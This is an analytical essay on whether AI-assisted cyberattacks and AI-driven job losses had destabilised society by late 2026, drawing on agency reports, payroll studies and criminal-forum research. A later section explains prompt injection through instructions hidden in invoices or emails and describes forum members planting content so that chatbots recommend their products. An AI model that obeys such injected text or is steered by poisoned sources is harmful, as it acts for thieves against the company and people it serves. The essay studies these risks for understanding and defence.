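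Those who report attacks have interests of their own. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies gain from presenting small experiments as a major phenomenon, and that they and the AI companies seldom publish the underlying data. A victim may also find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI than an old password. The NCSC and the FBI sell no products, but an agency usually draws more criticism for overlooking a threat than for overstating it. The forum studies are therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed ordinary cybercrime by mid-2026. The agencies' reports agree well enough to establish that attacks increased afterwards, but not how much they increased or what share of the increase AI caused.

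### Preventable attacks and the attackers' advantage

According to Martin, the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least for now. Yet David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Organisations cannot yet rely on AI to defend a network by itself, whereas an attacker can tolerate a tool that often fails.

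The two statements are compatible because one concerns each attack and the other concerns the total. Suppose 5,000 of a country's 100,000 organisations have a serious but familiar weakness, and attackers have time to examine 2% of all organisations. They will find about 100 of the weak ones. If AI lets them examine 40%, they will find about 2,000. That is 20 times as many victims, even though each could have protected itself.

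The share of recorded software flaws that attackers exploit can also mislead, because it can stay the same while the number of exploited flaws rises. Suppose researchers record 50,000 flaws in one year and, with the help of AI, 100,000 in the next. If attackers exploit 1% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000.

Such a count is a poor measure of the number of victims, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands. It would also exclude some of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks. The NCSC's examples include forgotten access keys, which are an organisation's own mistakes rather than defects in a published program.

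### Whether any attack destabilised a society

None of the documented attacks impaired institutions or essential services across a society. The South Korean thefts caused separate losses. The attack on the European Commission came closer because it disrupted a major public institution for more than a week, but the systems that reportedly failed mainly served the Commission's own staff. Translation was a partial exception, since the EU makes law in 24 languages and a long interruption could have delayed legislation.

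More people noticed a series of failures in the United States in mid-November. Microsoft 365 went down, aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours, and several large banks had problems. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) reported on 17 November that no evidence linked these outages to the tool, although they began at about the time of the FBI's first alert, and that technical faults explained several of them.

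The attack on the backup service suggests how separate losses could turn into widespread disruption. Many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, so an intruder who controls one supplier may be able to disable thousands of its customers on the same day. Thieves usually have little to gain from that, and the NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. But a hostile government may want that disruption, and the FBI lists state-backed groups among the users of ARTEX.

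The NCSC, in *Cyber chief*, expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast could come true without destabilising society. For example, a thief who used AI to copy a power company's customer records would have attacked critical infrastructure without interrupting the power supply.

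## How the automation of jobs changes cybercrime

Ngo's question supposes that machines have already taken over many important jobs, which could unsettle a society even if nobody turned to crime. In his 2021 essay he argued that inequality is limited today because most people have skills they can sell, and that automation could make most of those skills much less valuable. The labour of horses lost value in a similar way after the industrial revolution. Ngo did not expect inequality alone to do lasting damage where elections and the rule of law survive, since poorer citizens could vote for redistribution, but he thought inequality would make a political system easier to subvert.

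### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed figures on how much work AI has replaced come from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could automate their tasks.

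Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% means that exposed jobs employed 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). It doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Young people in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The gap opened because firms hired fewer newcomers, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

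The shortfall is also small compared with the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The shortfall is therefore at most about 1.2% of total employment in the sample, while total employment grew by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim to have measured an effect of AI. Two findings support the view that AI is the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use the model Claude mainly to do tasks for them rather than to help them work, and the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

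Other results are less clear. Employment of the youngest workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and home working reduces it to 8 points, with a 95% interval from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain. But these adjustments may remove part of a real effect, because AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job.

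Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected the AI explanation for the 16% decline reported in an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations followed different trends before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. But they say the difference was back to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal.

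The French study *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published in October 2026, reported a similar change in hiring. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. If a firm of 100 people used to hire and lose ten each year, and now hires and loses seven, it stays the same size. Nobody there has become unemployed, but three people who would have got a job must look elsewhere.

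Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate any effect of AI from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

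The three countries' results conflict less than they seem to. The American figure isolates one age group, whereas the French headcount covers whole firms, where a small loss among the young can easily be hidden in the total. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it shows a wider gap than national surveys do. Timing may matter too, because the American gap was 15% in July 2025 and was still widening in June 2026, six months after Mehdi and Frenette's data end. Canada also had shocks of its own.

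None of the studies found mass displacement, and an effect of this size does not meet the working definition of destabilising, but that could change. Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

### From lost work to crime

In their forum study, Hughes, Collier and Thomas suggest that AI may disrupt cybercrime most through its effect on the labour market. They think mass layoffs and a weak job market could push skilled developers into fraud and hacking.

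The argument rests partly on the finding that AI coding tools did little for beginners, and so did not give criminals skills they lacked. Unemployed developers would already have those skills. Until recently, well-paid legitimate jobs also kept able people out of cybercrime, and a weak job market would make this less likely. If this is right, companies that replace programmers with AI could increase cybercrime more than criminals who use chatbots to write malicious code.

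The forums contain some evidence of economic pressure. Discussion of AI and job losses rose sharply from mid-2025. Late that year, one member complained that freelance web development no longer provided an income because so many people were using AI to make websites and advertising themselves as professionals. In the first half of 2026, many members reported falling prices for software services and a shortage of freelance work. Some were doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

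But these people were already on the forums, so their complaints aren't evidence that layoffs brought anyone there. Forum members may also blame AI for problems that have other causes. Falling prices could discourage newcomers, since a developer who can't sell code to legitimate clients may find that criminals pay less for it too.

Hughes and colleagues' own account has a further difficulty, because programming is only a small part of most cybercrime. A few hundred extra programmers would hardly change the Myanmar scam operation where 87% of the labour was scripted conversation. But they might matter a great deal in the smaller part of cybercrime that depends on finding new ways into well-defended networks, where a few able people can do a lot of damage.

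The employment studies also suggest that the people most affected so far are mostly young people who never got a first job, rather than the experienced developers in the argument, who lost one. The Bank of Canada likewise attributes the rise since 2019 in unemployment risk for highly exposed workers mainly to difficulty finding work, because their rates of losing or leaving a job stayed about the same as in less exposed occupations. A computer science graduate without a job may also be tempted by fraud, but has less experience to offer.

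There are exceptions. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, reported in June 2026 that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and information technology, two industries whose staff have knowledge that is useful for theft. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Their own payroll data cover employees, so they would not include the freelancers who post many of the complaints on the forums.

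Hughes and colleagues offer no data that follow people from a lost job into crime, so the link between AI layoffs and cybercrime remains conjecture. A good test would compare people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar people who kept theirs, and count the offences each group later committed. Mass layoffs suit this test because employers cut whole departments, so the people who leave are less likely to be those already in trouble. Even then, arrest and court records could miss much of the effect, since many online offenders work under false names and across borders. Researchers would also have to count cybercrime separately from other offences to find out whether developers had turned to hacking or to something else.

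Hughes and colleagues suggest that, if the conjecture is correct, the most important policies may be those that deal with the consequences of labour market disruption, rather than criminal justice policies.

### Automated work as a target

Automation can change cybercrime even if it creates no new criminals, because thieves must deceive AI systems instead of the workers they replaced. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot always tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, such as an invoice or email, so that the AI system acts for the attacker.

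Suppose software that checks invoices accepts one in every 100 fraudulent ones. A clerk then reviews everything the software accepts and misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one fraudulent invoice in 1,000 gets paid. Without the clerk, ten times as many do. A clerk who trusts the software adds almost no protection. Removing human review creates the same risk in a personnel system that can change the bank account that receives an employee's salary. A thief then only needs to submit a request that the system accepts, instead of having to persuade someone in the payroll office.

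Hughes and colleagues expected many of AI's early effects on cybercrime to come from legitimate companies adopting it. They point to reports of users who got data or free services out of company chatbots by prompting them, a simple form of prompt injection. They also cite warnings that an intruder could use a company's internal AI model to reach confidential data. But they found no practical discussion on the forums of how to exploit companies' AI systems, apart from some talk of badly made websites built with AI.

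One reason may be that there was little to attack yet. Two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, according to Genre and Parpais, but using a chatbot is very different from letting an agent make payments unsupervised. Hughes and colleagues suggest most companies had not managed to automate whole processes with agents, and they expect new criminal markets to appear if companies succeed.

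Some forum members were already planting material on Reddit and other sites that chatbots draw on, hoping that the chatbots would recommend their products. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that a chatbot used for questions about a particular niche, although this had not yet brought any visitors. The same method could steer an automated purchasing system towards a fraudulent supplier.

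In November 2026, India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued a more serious warning, describing AI-assisted attacks that had caused unauthorised payments at financial firms and at technology companies that support government-linked payments or pay suppliers. The Hacker News reported in *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) that the attackers altered business records or approval relationships, and the normal payment process then made the payments. CERT-In did not disclose how much money the victims lost.

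Such a theft can go unnoticed because, once an intruder has replaced a supplier's bank details in the company's records, every later step can be correct. The invoice is genuine, the amount matches and the right person approves it, but the money goes to the thief. An extra human check when the payment is made may not help, since the checker sees the same false record. The company needs someone to verify the change itself, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number obtained earlier. CERT-In said the attackers had exploited weaknesses in this kind of independent verification.

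It is less clear whether the abused processes were automated. CERT-In referred to trusted systems and established approval procedures, which could involve software, staff or both. In a separate advisory on attacks against banks and other financial companies, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre mentioned automated fund systems as a target and reported unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. But an automated system may not contain any AI. The AI that the authorities described belonged to the attackers, and neither advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News, mentions prompt injection. The Indian cases are good evidence that thieves can abuse a trusted process to steal from its owner, but not that replacing clerks with AI made the thefts possible.

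Faster attacks make such processes harder to protect. CERT-In said that in one campaign against Indian organisations, AI agents had cut the time between initial access and final impact from days to a few hours. A company that compares its payments with its records every evening might catch a theft that takes three days to prepare, but if the thief needs only three hours, the money may be gone before the next check.

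### When one system runs a service

The consequences would be much greater if the automated process were an essential service. In 2019 the London delegates rated disrupting AI-controlled systems as very harmful but comparatively hard to achieve. Ngo considered a related danger in 2021, that a single AI system might come to manage something like the electricity grid, so that one bug or virus could cause havoc. He thought normal mechanisms would handle this fairly predictable problem, especially because people mistrust AI and doubt its reliability.

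A reader replied that Ngo might be neglecting deliberate misuse, such as someone using narrow AI to manipulate the stock market. The reader disclaimed any expertise but did not see how existing mechanisms would easily prevent this. As evidence that the market is fragile, the reader cited the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes. The crash only partly supports this, because prices recovered much of the loss the same day.

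The later evidence supports the reader's view on deliberate misuse. The thefts in India got past ordinary controls because the attackers had studied how those controls worked, which a bug cannot do. General mistrust of AI offers little protection against an attacker who uses the victim's own approved procedures. Ngo's prediction about centralised services has not really been tested, because none of the documented attacks hit an essential service run by a single AI system. The attack on the European Commission gives some idea of how long recovery can take, and a disruption of that length would be far too long for electricity, though it is tolerable for leave requests.
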